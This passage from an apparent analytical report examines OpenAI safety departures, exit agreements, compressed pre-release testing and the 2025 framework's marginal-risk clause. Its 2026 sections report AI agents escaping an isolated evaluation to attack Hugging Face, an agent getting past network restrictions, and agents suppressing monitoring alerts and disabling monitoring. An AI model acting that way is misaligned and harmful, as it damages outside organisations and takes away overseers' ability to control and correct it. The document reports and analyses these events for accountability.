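In August 2024 Saunders and Kokotajlo also wrote together to Scott Wiener, a Californian state senator, about his bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. They said that OpenAI's objections to the bill did not seem to be in good faith. Kokotajlo called OpenAI's opposition a kind of betrayal of an earlier plan, under which companies would first make voluntary commitments on dangerous capabilities, which legislators would then use as a template.

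### Staff who gave other reasons

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024. The technology news site The Information reported that the company had accused him of leaking information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with directors after a serious security incident. He said the company reprimanded him for this and later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. By his account, the supposed leak was a document on preparing for AGI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive.

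OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his departure. Both sides agree that he raised security concerns and that OpenAI accused him of sharing information outside the company. They disagree about which of the two led OpenAI to dismiss him, and only the company's personnel records could show that.

Aschenbrenner complained that OpenAI protected its technology badly, which a company could do with or without strong competitors. He did not object to racing as such, and Lovely lists him with Altman and Amodei among the prominent advocates of the idea that democracies must beat China in building superhuman AI.

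Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024. He had taken charge of OpenAI's alignment work after Leike resigned, so few people were better placed to complain about a lack of resources. He wrote that he was leaving to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, not for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in the field. His statement does not contradict Leike's, since he was describing a later period and a different arrangement of the work, but it does show that not everyone on Goldman's list of departures was a critic of the company.

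Another former researcher accused OpenAI of breaking copyright law when it trained its models. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported the accusation alongside the resignation of Miles Brundage, who worked on policy. The accusation is serious, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI gave its safety teams enough people and compute.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left in September 2024. In recorded testimony for Musk's lawsuit, she said that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", set executives against each other and undermined her in her job, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 because she feared that the company would fall apart. Her testimony supports the governance explanation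 more directly than anything the safety researchers said, though it concerns how Altman treated executives, not how the company funded safety.

### Brundage and the closure of the AGI Readiness team

Brundage resigned in October 2024 after six years at OpenAI, where he had been head of policy research and then senior adviser for AGI readiness. He defined readiness roughly as the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI systems safely, securely and beneficially. In his farewell essay, which Lovely quotes at length, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either.

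Brundage did not mean this as an accusation, though headlines presented it as one. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find the statement controversial, and that whether developers were already ready was a separate question from whether they were on track to be ready in time. He also applied the statement to every leading developer, so it is not evidence that OpenAI was less ready than its rivals.

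He said he left mainly for independence, because he wanted to publish freely and work on questions that affected the whole industry. He accepted that companies may reasonably restrict what their researchers publish, and had helped write OpenAI's rules himself, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much". Kokotajlo had also complained about publishing two months earlier, so the two men agreed on this point despite differing greatly in tone.

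Brundage also wrote that the interests of private companies and of society can diverge, and that regulation could help. He warned that if democratic countries treated AI as a race against autocratic ones, developers would be more likely to cut corners on safety and security. This is close to the competition explanation, but it concerns rivalry between countries.

OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. In his message to colleagues, he said the economic research group, which had until recently been part of the team, would move under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The remaining staff would join various other teams, and he was working with his colleague Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team.

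Brundage's message is better evidence for the reorganisation explanation, because OpenAI published much less about where the Superalignment researchers went. Brundage named a destination for at least the economic research and some of the other projects. But a plan to transfer work doesn't prove that anyone continued it. Rosie Campbell, a member of Brundage's team, saw no opening elsewhere in the company for the work she wanted to do, and left.

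The team had also advised executives and the board on whether the company was ready for what it was building. Staff who moved to a product or economics group could continue their research there, but they could not as easily keep the job of telling leaders when the company was unprepared.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing a great deal of money if they criticised it. Part of employees' pay was equity, a stake in the company that they earned over time by staying. When they resigned, OpenAI asked them to sign an agreement never to disparage the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who refused could lose the equity they had already earned. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, this equity was often the vast majority of an employee's total pay, and the practice went back to at least 2019.

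Kokotajlo refused to sign. He said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He then described the terms to Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox, who published the story on 17 May, the same day as Leike's thread.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then reported that company documents with his signature on them gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released them from the promise not to disparage the company unless the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but he had good reason to expect to lose it when he refused to sign.

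Because of these agreements, readers can infer very little about what someone thought from a friendly or silent departure before late May 2024. Sutskever wrote his warm farewell on 14 May, while the terms were still in force. Nobody outside the company knows whether the terms affected what he wrote, but they are a reason not to treat his message as an endorsement.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, and two were from Google DeepMind. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They also argued that whistleblower law offers little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

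The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

- to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to stop using employees' vested equity to punish it;
- to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a qualified independent body;
- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- to refrain from retaliating against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

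OpenAI replied with nearly the same statement it later gave Goldman about Kokotajlo's count. It also said that staff already had an anonymous hotline.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, even though the company had withdrawn the equity terms almost two weeks earlier. In his farewell message, Brundage told colleagues that people nearly always overestimate the consequences of raising concerns. But he was one of the best-known policy researchers in the field and was speaking mostly of criticism inside the company, so a junior engineer who criticised OpenAI in public would have had more to fear.

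### Campbell's testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Campbell resigned in late 2024. In a message quoted by Futurism, she wrote that she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts" of roughly the past year and by the loss of so many people who had shaped OpenAI's culture. She did not say which shifts she meant.

She was more specific when Musk's lawyers called her as a witness on 7 May 2026. She testified that during her time at OpenAI, the company had come to focus less on research and more on commercial products. She was also concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's reinstatement lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. On the AGI Readiness team, she had studied the risks of AGI, especially the danger that a few companies would control most of the world's AI capability. She told the jury that OpenAI would have difficulty achieving its mission without that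 kind of work.

OpenAI's lawyers then asked her about compute. According to The Mendocino Voice, she acknowledged that OpenAI needed computing power to develop commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

The question concerned OpenAI's central defence, that it could pursue its mission only by raising very large sums. Campbell conceded little, but the Superalignment team's main complaint, that it had too few chips, weakens her answer. Much of OpenAI's compute came through its deals with Microsoft, so a nonprofit without that money might have protected its safety researchers from product pressure and still left them unable to run their experiments. Campbell's own team did policy work, which needs very little compute, and this may be why the mission looked less expensive to her than it would have to Leike.

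On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find for OpenAI. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explains that they found Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it as her own, and Musk said he would appeal. She had said that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI. The jury therefore neither accepted nor rejected what Campbell said about OpenAI's priorities.

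### Weighing what leavers say

People who resign are not a random sample of the staff. The 16 or so long-term safety researchers still at OpenAI in August 2024 had seen much of what those who left had seen, but the public has heard far less from them. Some may have thought the complaints were exaggerated, and others may have agreed with them but kept quiet.

The insiders who defended OpenAI in court also had interests. Achiam, now its chief futurist, testified that his stake in the company was worth more than $50 million. Kolter told the jury that in his experience OpenAI had not "prioritized profit over safety". But he joined the board in August 2024, three months after the company closed the Superalignment team, so he was not on the board when the team's researchers were asking for compute.

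The jobs people take after leaving OpenAI can affect what they say about it. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, Murati co-founded an AI company, and Kokotajlo and Brundage went into AI policy research and advocacy. Shivon Zilis, a former director who testified that the board had been extremely concerned about the way OpenAI released ChatGPT, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But a person's views may have come before the new job, since somebody who concludes that OpenAI is unsafe has a good reason to join a competitor or campaign for regulation.

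A statement carries more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest. When Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, its closest rival, he praised OpenAI's commitment to alignment, which did nothing to benefit his new employer. He may only have been polite about former colleagues, but his praise is still harder to dismiss than that of an executive who stayed.

Memory is another problem. Campbell's 2024 message and her 2026 testimony are consistent, but only the testimony, as reported, names commercial products as the change that troubled her. She may have been tactful when she left, or two years of public argument may have sharpened her view. The Mendocino Voice also reported her as saying she learned at the end of 2024 that both long-term safety teams would close, although OpenAI had closed Superalignment that May. The error may be the reporter's. Either way, documents from the time are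 a better source for dates, and they can also show what people thought before they had a reason to revise it. For instance, Brundage wrote in 2019 that OpenAI's plan for a for-profit arm had worried him at first, but that he had come to accept it, partly because so many colleagues had raised the same concern.

Lovely suggests that some people hold back criticism for another reason. A researcher who denounces OpenAI may put pressure on it to change, but may also discourage other safety-minded people from working there, which would be a loss if the company's leaders are open to persuasion. He thinks this could explain Brundage's mild tone. That is possible, but readers who treat criticism as proof of a problem and mild words as a sign of hidden criticism will reach the same conclusion whatever a departing researcher writes. Without other evidence, it is safer to take Brundage at his word.

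Sworn testimony deserves more trust than an interview because lying under oath is a crime and the other side can question the witness. But the parties choose the witnesses and the subjects. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used statements by Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI, and his lawyers had little reason to call a former employee who thought the company had treated safety well.

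The claim about exit agreements is the best supported of those that departing researchers made in 2024. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his wealth by refusing to sign, Vox obtained the documents, and Altman admitted that they had contained a provision for cancelling equity. The claim of a compute shortage has weaker support because nobody has published the records. Kokotajlo's count of departures comes from him alone, though outsiders can check many of the names.

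The broadest claim, that OpenAI put products ahead of safety, is the hardest to test. Leike, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Campbell all said something like it, but they had worked in the same small part of the company and some of them campaigned together, so they are not four independent witnesses. They knew at first hand what happened to their own projects, budgets and teams, but much less about why executives made the decisions behind it. Kokotajlo said that Altman and Brockman seemed to be "consolidating power" but acknowledged that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes. Murati had that access and helped decide on the Superalignment team's requests for compute, but her reported testimony was about Altman's honesty, not why the team was refused.

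## Shorter safety testing before OpenAI's launches in 2024 and 2025

Outsiders can compare a model's launch date with the date testers received it to check how long OpenAI tested it before selling it, though they can't see why the company's executives refused a team compute. The people who review the results also need time, or they can't act on what the tests find.

### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Sutskever and Leike resigned. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which it had adopted in December 2023. In July, three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through the new tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party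 before the tests had begun, and the testers then squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

OpenAI did not dispute that the tests were done in a week. A member of its preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete them but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and had committed to allowing more time in future.

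The preparedness team's work also extended beyond that single week. Its representative saw in April that time would be tight. The team held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Company leaders, including Murati, agreed that OpenAI would instead launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the evaluations found anything alarming.

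The fallback plan was a sensible precaution, but a bad result would have changed the version OpenAI launched but not the launch date. The plan also offered no protection against a danger that the testers had no time to find. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse them.

In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which opened on 14 May. The Journal also reported that OpenAI released the model despite concerns that it was too risky and had not been tested enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024). Slashdot's summary of the Journal article, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, mentions employees' complaints about rushed launches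 in general.

If the Journal is right, OpenAI's testers had less time as a direct result of a competitor's schedule. Launching two weeks after Google's conference would have lost OpenAI some publicity, but hardly its technical position. Competition gave OpenAI's leaders a motive to hurry, but they could have waited without much harm to the company.

OpenAI may also have rushed launches before GPT-4o. Saunders, the former Superalignment researcher, said in a podcast interview that he noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left in February 2024, so he must have been describing earlier products.

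### The Financial Times report of April 2025

Nine months after OpenAI said it would allow more time, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting much less. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that normally took several months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says some had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that OpenAI was racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. A current tester called this reckless and said it was time to be "more cautious, not less". Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reports the same finding, but all three outlets relied on the Financial Times, so they don't independently confirm it.

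Johannes Heidecke, an OpenAI safety executive, defended the company's methods, saying automation had helped it find a good balance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

GPT-4 is a demanding standard for comparison, because it was a new generation of model and OpenAI used those six months to improve its behaviour as well as to test it. By 2025 the company was releasing models much more often. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists six releases for which the company had published safety results, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. They came about two months apart on average, so testing each for six months would have meant testing about three at once.

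But the faster pace of releases does not explain why OpenAI cut testing to days, because even a single team testing one release after another would have had nearly two months for each.

### The adjustment clause

OpenAI published the new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April, five days after the Financial Times report. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" that risk. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

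Another developer might release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, a clause headed "Marginal risk" lets it change the level of safeguards it requires in that area. It may do so only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

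The clause is about safeguards and gives OpenAI no permission to shorten its tests.

The reasoning is that safeguards achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. For example, a rival's model might already explain to anyone who asks how to break into a hospital's computers. If OpenAI's model refuses, the attacker can use the rival's, while honest security engineers lose a useful tool. This argument works only if the rival's model is as capable and as easy to obtain. It also fails if the rival later fixes or withdraws its model, because attackers could then exploit OpenAI's weaker safeguards.

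*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported critics' reactions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said competitive pressure governed the company's decisions and that nothing it promised about safety was "carved in stone".

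OpenAI says the clause's conditions are meant to avoid a race to the bottom, and they do prevent an endless one. If OpenAI stood at 8 on a scale of protection and a rival released a dangerous model at 3, OpenAI could go down to 4, provided it judged that this added no meaningful risk. Other companies with the same clause could follow, but none could use it to go below 3. The least careful developer would then set the minimum for everyone else, which is still a large concession to competition.

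OpenAI itself judges whether a change would increase the overall risk. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI has to announce the change, so outsiders would at least know about it. Another part of the framework requires the Safety Advisory Group to consider the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't have to announce this, so a rival's conduct could influence an ordinary release without the public being told.

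The requirement to confirm what a rival has done may be the hardest to meet. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman acknowledged in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals' standards are comparable. Without that knowledge, OpenAI would struggle to use the clause properly.

Goldman and Kahn also wrote that OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) applied that limit to the risk remaining after safeguards, so the company could already release a model with dangerous capabilities if its safeguards were good enough. The larger change in 2025 was that OpenAI's standard for good enough safeguards could now depend on what a rival did.

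Marcus went further than the text allows, because the clause permits OpenAI to lower its standards but does not show that competition governs its decisions. OpenAI was still applying this framework in September 2026, when it declared its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, has no equivalent clause. The 2025 clause is still unusually direct evidence for the competition explanation, because OpenAI stated in its own safety rules that a competitor's lower standards could lead it to lower its own.

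### The "code red" of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3, a strong competitor to OpenAI's models, in November 2025. At the start of December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and told them to focus on improving ChatGPT, The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported. OpenAI delayed work on advertising, on AI agents for shopping and health, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman also encouraged staff to transfer temporarily to work on ChatGPT.

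All the delayed projects that the press named were products. The episode shows how quickly a rival's launch could change what people at OpenAI worked on, but in this case the company moved staff and attention from newer products to its main one. There is no good evidence that safety teams lost staff or attention.

The testers could still have lost time. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, less than two weeks after the memo. Most of the work on it must have come before the code red, so the release date alone doesn't show whether the testers had to hurry. That depends on when OpenAI had originally planned to launch the model and when the testers received the final version.

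### When a short test is enough

OpenAI mainly answers the complaints about time by saying it now uses two kinds of test. Every model covered by the 2025 framework goes through automated evaluations, with preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as weeks of probing by human experts, a laboratory study or an assessment by an outside organisation. OpenAI says it needs automated tests because it updates its models more often. The TechCrunch report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) describes the same change as relying more on automation to speed up product development, which is compatible with OpenAI's explanation.

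An automated test can be enough for a model that is far from dangerous. If a model can't answer the basic questions a novice would need to ask to make a known pathogen, nobody needs a two-month laboratory study to find out whether it could guide the whole process. This probably applied to GPT-4o. Even the employees who complained expected it to pass, and OpenAI later wrote that its models had until then been safe to release in the areas it tracked because of their limited abilities.

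That reassurance had weakened by April 2025, when the new framework described OpenAI as "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. Slow tests matter most when a model is near a threshold, so the testers who spoke to the Financial Times had a stronger case than those who complained about GPT-4o, even if both groups had only a week.

A short test can reveal a dangerous capability as conclusively as a long one, but if testers find nothing, the result is only as reliable as their search. OpenAI accepts this in its framework, which treats any one-time test as a "lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work.

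More staff can make up for some of the lost time. Sixty testers working for a week put in as many hours as ten working for six weeks. But they have less opportunity to learn from one another's results, and adding staff doesn't make a laboratory experiment run faster.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company's new framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. In these tests, staff train a model further, for example on biology, to see how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. The framework now mentions them mainly for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) OpenAI plans to publish. Adler was still glad that OpenAI had updated the framework, and said the update had probably taken a lot of work that wasn't strictly required.

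The company also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would instead rely on usage rules and monitoring. A safety researcher with no connection to OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was just trying to increase revenue.

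The short test of GPT-4o may have missed a problem with persuasion. According to The Wall Street Journal, an analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. If the Journal's sources are right, the company learned this only once the public was using the model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published that August, rated the persuasion risk "medium", which the company's framework allowed at the time.

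Repeating the tests with more time would be the best way to find out whether the short ones were good enough. OpenAI could give outside testers three months with a model it has already released, which would not delay a launch. If they found no dangerous capabilities that the original testers had missed in several models, the company's confidence in automation would look justified. If they kept finding capabilities that had been missed, the original tests were too short or badly designed.

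More testing time doesn't make up for badly designed tests, and a company could learn less from six months of poor tests than from a week of good ones. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* summarizes testimony from Toner, the former director, that the field has no clear-cut way to test for safety and that people throw things together to see what happens. She thought the methods of OpenAI's safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

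OpenAI's internal records could show whether testers had any power over the launch. They would show when leaders fixed the date, when testers received the version that customers would use, and whether the results ever changed the schedule. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its research to "take the time necessary" for better safeguards, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

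Even people inside OpenAI may not know what it promised on safety or whether it followed through. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". Outsiders depend on what OpenAI publishes, and the company released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in the same week that it updated its framework, saying the model was not a frontier model.

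## OpenAI in 2026: more departures, serious incidents and added safety spending

When Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he was arranging for some of the AGI Readiness team's projects to move to a new team, Mission Alignment. OpenAI closed that team also, in February 2026, so any project that had moved there needed another team within about sixteen months. Work can survive two transfers, but each new manager has to decide again whether to spend time on it, so each closure makes it harder to rely on reorganisation as an explanation.

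### Two exits from different parts of the company

The research scientist Zoë Hitzig resigned the same month over advertising in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had postponed during its code red two months earlier. According to Tech Brew (2026), she announced her resignation in The New York Times, writing that users had entrusted the chatbot with an unprecedented "archive of human candor". OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and to keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig compared the company's path to Facebook's and feared that its growing advertising business would soon lead it to abandon these promises.

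Her complaint was about how OpenAI makes money, which relates only indirectly to safety resources. A company that depends on advertising has one more reason to assign staff to keeping people on the product.

Johannes Heidecke, who had defended OpenAI's faster testing in 2025, had also left his post as head of safety by early October 2026. Mint mentioned his exit that month in an article about another resignation, but gave no date or reason for it. His exit is weak evidence about safety resources, because an executive may leave after losing an argument over staff or compute, or may just want a different job.

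### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. The models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI announced it on 21 July. The company says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

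NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors did not cover these evaluations, and that the company later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. So the company employed people who knew what to watch for, but they seem to have lacked either the compute and engineering time to monitor every run or the authority to insist on it.

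There were other incidents besides the July attack. Around the end of September, OpenAI said it had reviewed its agents' activity and notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its systems, according to BBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*. It added that a notice did not mean anyone's private information had been accessed. Anthropic and Meta also said publicly that their AI systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have, NPR reported.

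### Training pauses and the cost of monitoring

OpenAI said in its August post on pacing its research that it had responded by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards it for success. During the pause, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended monitoring to more of the company's systems. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after the post, according to its *Path to Astra*.

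The pause lasted only two weeks, but during that time the chips OpenAI had bought or rented to train its next products did other work or sat idle, while its competitors continued. Unlike with GPT-4o, OpenAI delayed its schedule for the safety work.

OpenAI described three layers of protection: monitoring to detect worrying behaviour so that staff can respond, alignment to make such behaviour less likely, and security to limit what a system can reach or affect. It also tightened the agents' network access and permissions and began preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

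The Next Web reported that OpenAI estimated the compute needed for the new monitoring at 20 percent, which could mean 20 percent of the compute used for ordinary work or 20 percent of the total. In the first case, monitoring adds 20 units to every 100 units of ordinary work and takes about 17 percent of the total. In the second, it adds 25 units to every 100. The increase across the whole company also depends on how much of its work OpenAI monitors. Monitoring half of it at the first rate would add 10 percent.

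Even at 10 percent, this would be several times the one to two percent of OpenAI's compute that the Superalignment team reportedly received. The two allocations had different uses, since monitoring covers the systems OpenAI is running now. But OpenAI found the compute after its own agents had attacked another company, which weakens one possible excuse for the earlier shortage, that a company under competitive pressure can't give safety work a large share of its chips.

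OpenAI also had little choice by then but to spend on monitoring. A developer that can't say what its agents are doing may lose customers and face regulators, so monitoring has commercial value that long-term alignment research mostly lacks.

The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* also quotes OpenAI as saying it is "investing significantly more" in being able to intervene quickly when its models misbehave. That phrase could describe almost any sum. The 20 percent estimate is more useful because OpenAI could later publish the share of its compute that monitoring actually used.

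Spending more on monitors doesn't guarantee that they work. In early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month later OpenAI published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The company expects AI models to take over most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, and hopes that this will let its safeguards keep up. That could keep costs down, but the company's safety would then depend on the defending models being trustworthy, which is the kind of alignment problem the Superalignment team was working on.

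### The September pause and the cancelled model

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). Tool use lets a model act, for instance by running code or opening web pages, as well as write text.

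News outlets reported this as a halt to the training of OpenAI's latest models. The pause may have been narrower, because the phrase "with tool-use" may apply to training as well, in which case training without tools could have continued. Either way, the pause went further than August's, which covered one type of training for models meant for release.

OpenAI said it would start again only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. It is unclear whether it has restarted. The company launched a model called GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, but had presumably trained it before the pause. In November it agreed to let outside researchers examine its largest reinforcement learning run to date, which may also predate the pause. If OpenAI announced when it restarted and listed the new safeguards, outsiders could judge whether it had met its own condition.

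OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it judged the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Sol, an update of a different model, took Astra's place at OpenAI's developer conference. It was less powerful than Astra and a fifth of the price.

This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch for safety. The company had already paid for most of the model's development, and it was falling behind its internal revenue forecast that autumn. But it also had commercial reasons not to launch, because a model that ignores instructions is a poor product and could have caused expensive accidents for customers who let it work on their own computers. A harder test would be whether OpenAI gives up the launch of a model that customers like but its safety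 staff object to.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers. The Wall Street Journal named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes all three as members of the safety team, while other outlets say only that at least two were.

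OpenAI told the news agency AFP that its investigation had "confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It said they had broken its policies and the trust its work depends on. Some of the conduct involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

All three had posted about the dangers of AI in the weeks before. Balesni wrote on 10 September that he thought AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans. Korbak wrote the next day that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The BBC said it understood, without naming its source, that OpenAI had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

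The timing therefore does not show that OpenAI punished them for their opinions. Korbak's post suggests that staff could criticise the company in public, which few would have dared to do before it dropped its exit terms in 2024. But the alleged offence was sharing information with people whose job was to check OpenAI's safety. OpenAI and Aschenbrenner had a similar dispute in 2024 over whether it dismissed him for leaking information or for giving a warning. To judge either case, outsiders would need to know exactly what the employees shared, with whom, and what the rules allowed.

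In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi wrote that the three had been closely involved in a report on the Hugging Face attack written by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He thought the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly to outside evaluators, whether or not they were justified. That seems likely. Employees who aren't sure which facts they may share will probably share fewer, and evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look.

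### David Robinson and the end of trial and error

Two days later The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay by David Robinson. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He had resigned that week and admitted that this had become "something of a cliché".

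Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, its method of making products safe by releasing a system, watching what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. He argued that trial and error guarantees failures, because a company has to make mistakes before it can learn from them. He thought this had become unacceptable now that developers were trying to build "artificial minds that could be smarter than we are" and that might not do what people want. He also warned that the models' abilities were growing faster than anyone's understanding of how to align them.

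Even a low risk of failure per launch can add up over many launches. If, hypothetically, each launch had an independent 5 percent chance of a serious failure, a company would have about a 46 percent chance of at least one serious failure over 12 launches. Lessons from earlier launches could reduce the risk of later ones, but more capable models could raise it.

Robinson blamed a culture more than any one decision. He thought that people who have succeeded through extreme confidence do not naturally have the humility this technology requires. In his view, they approach safety by starting with "unimpeded optimism" that they will solve problems as they arise, and rushing from one launch to the next leaves them too little time to be careful. He did not think OpenAI was unusual in this. He wrote that the future depended on "wisdom that Silicon Valley lacks", and that the companies building AI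 were not being "nearly careful enough".

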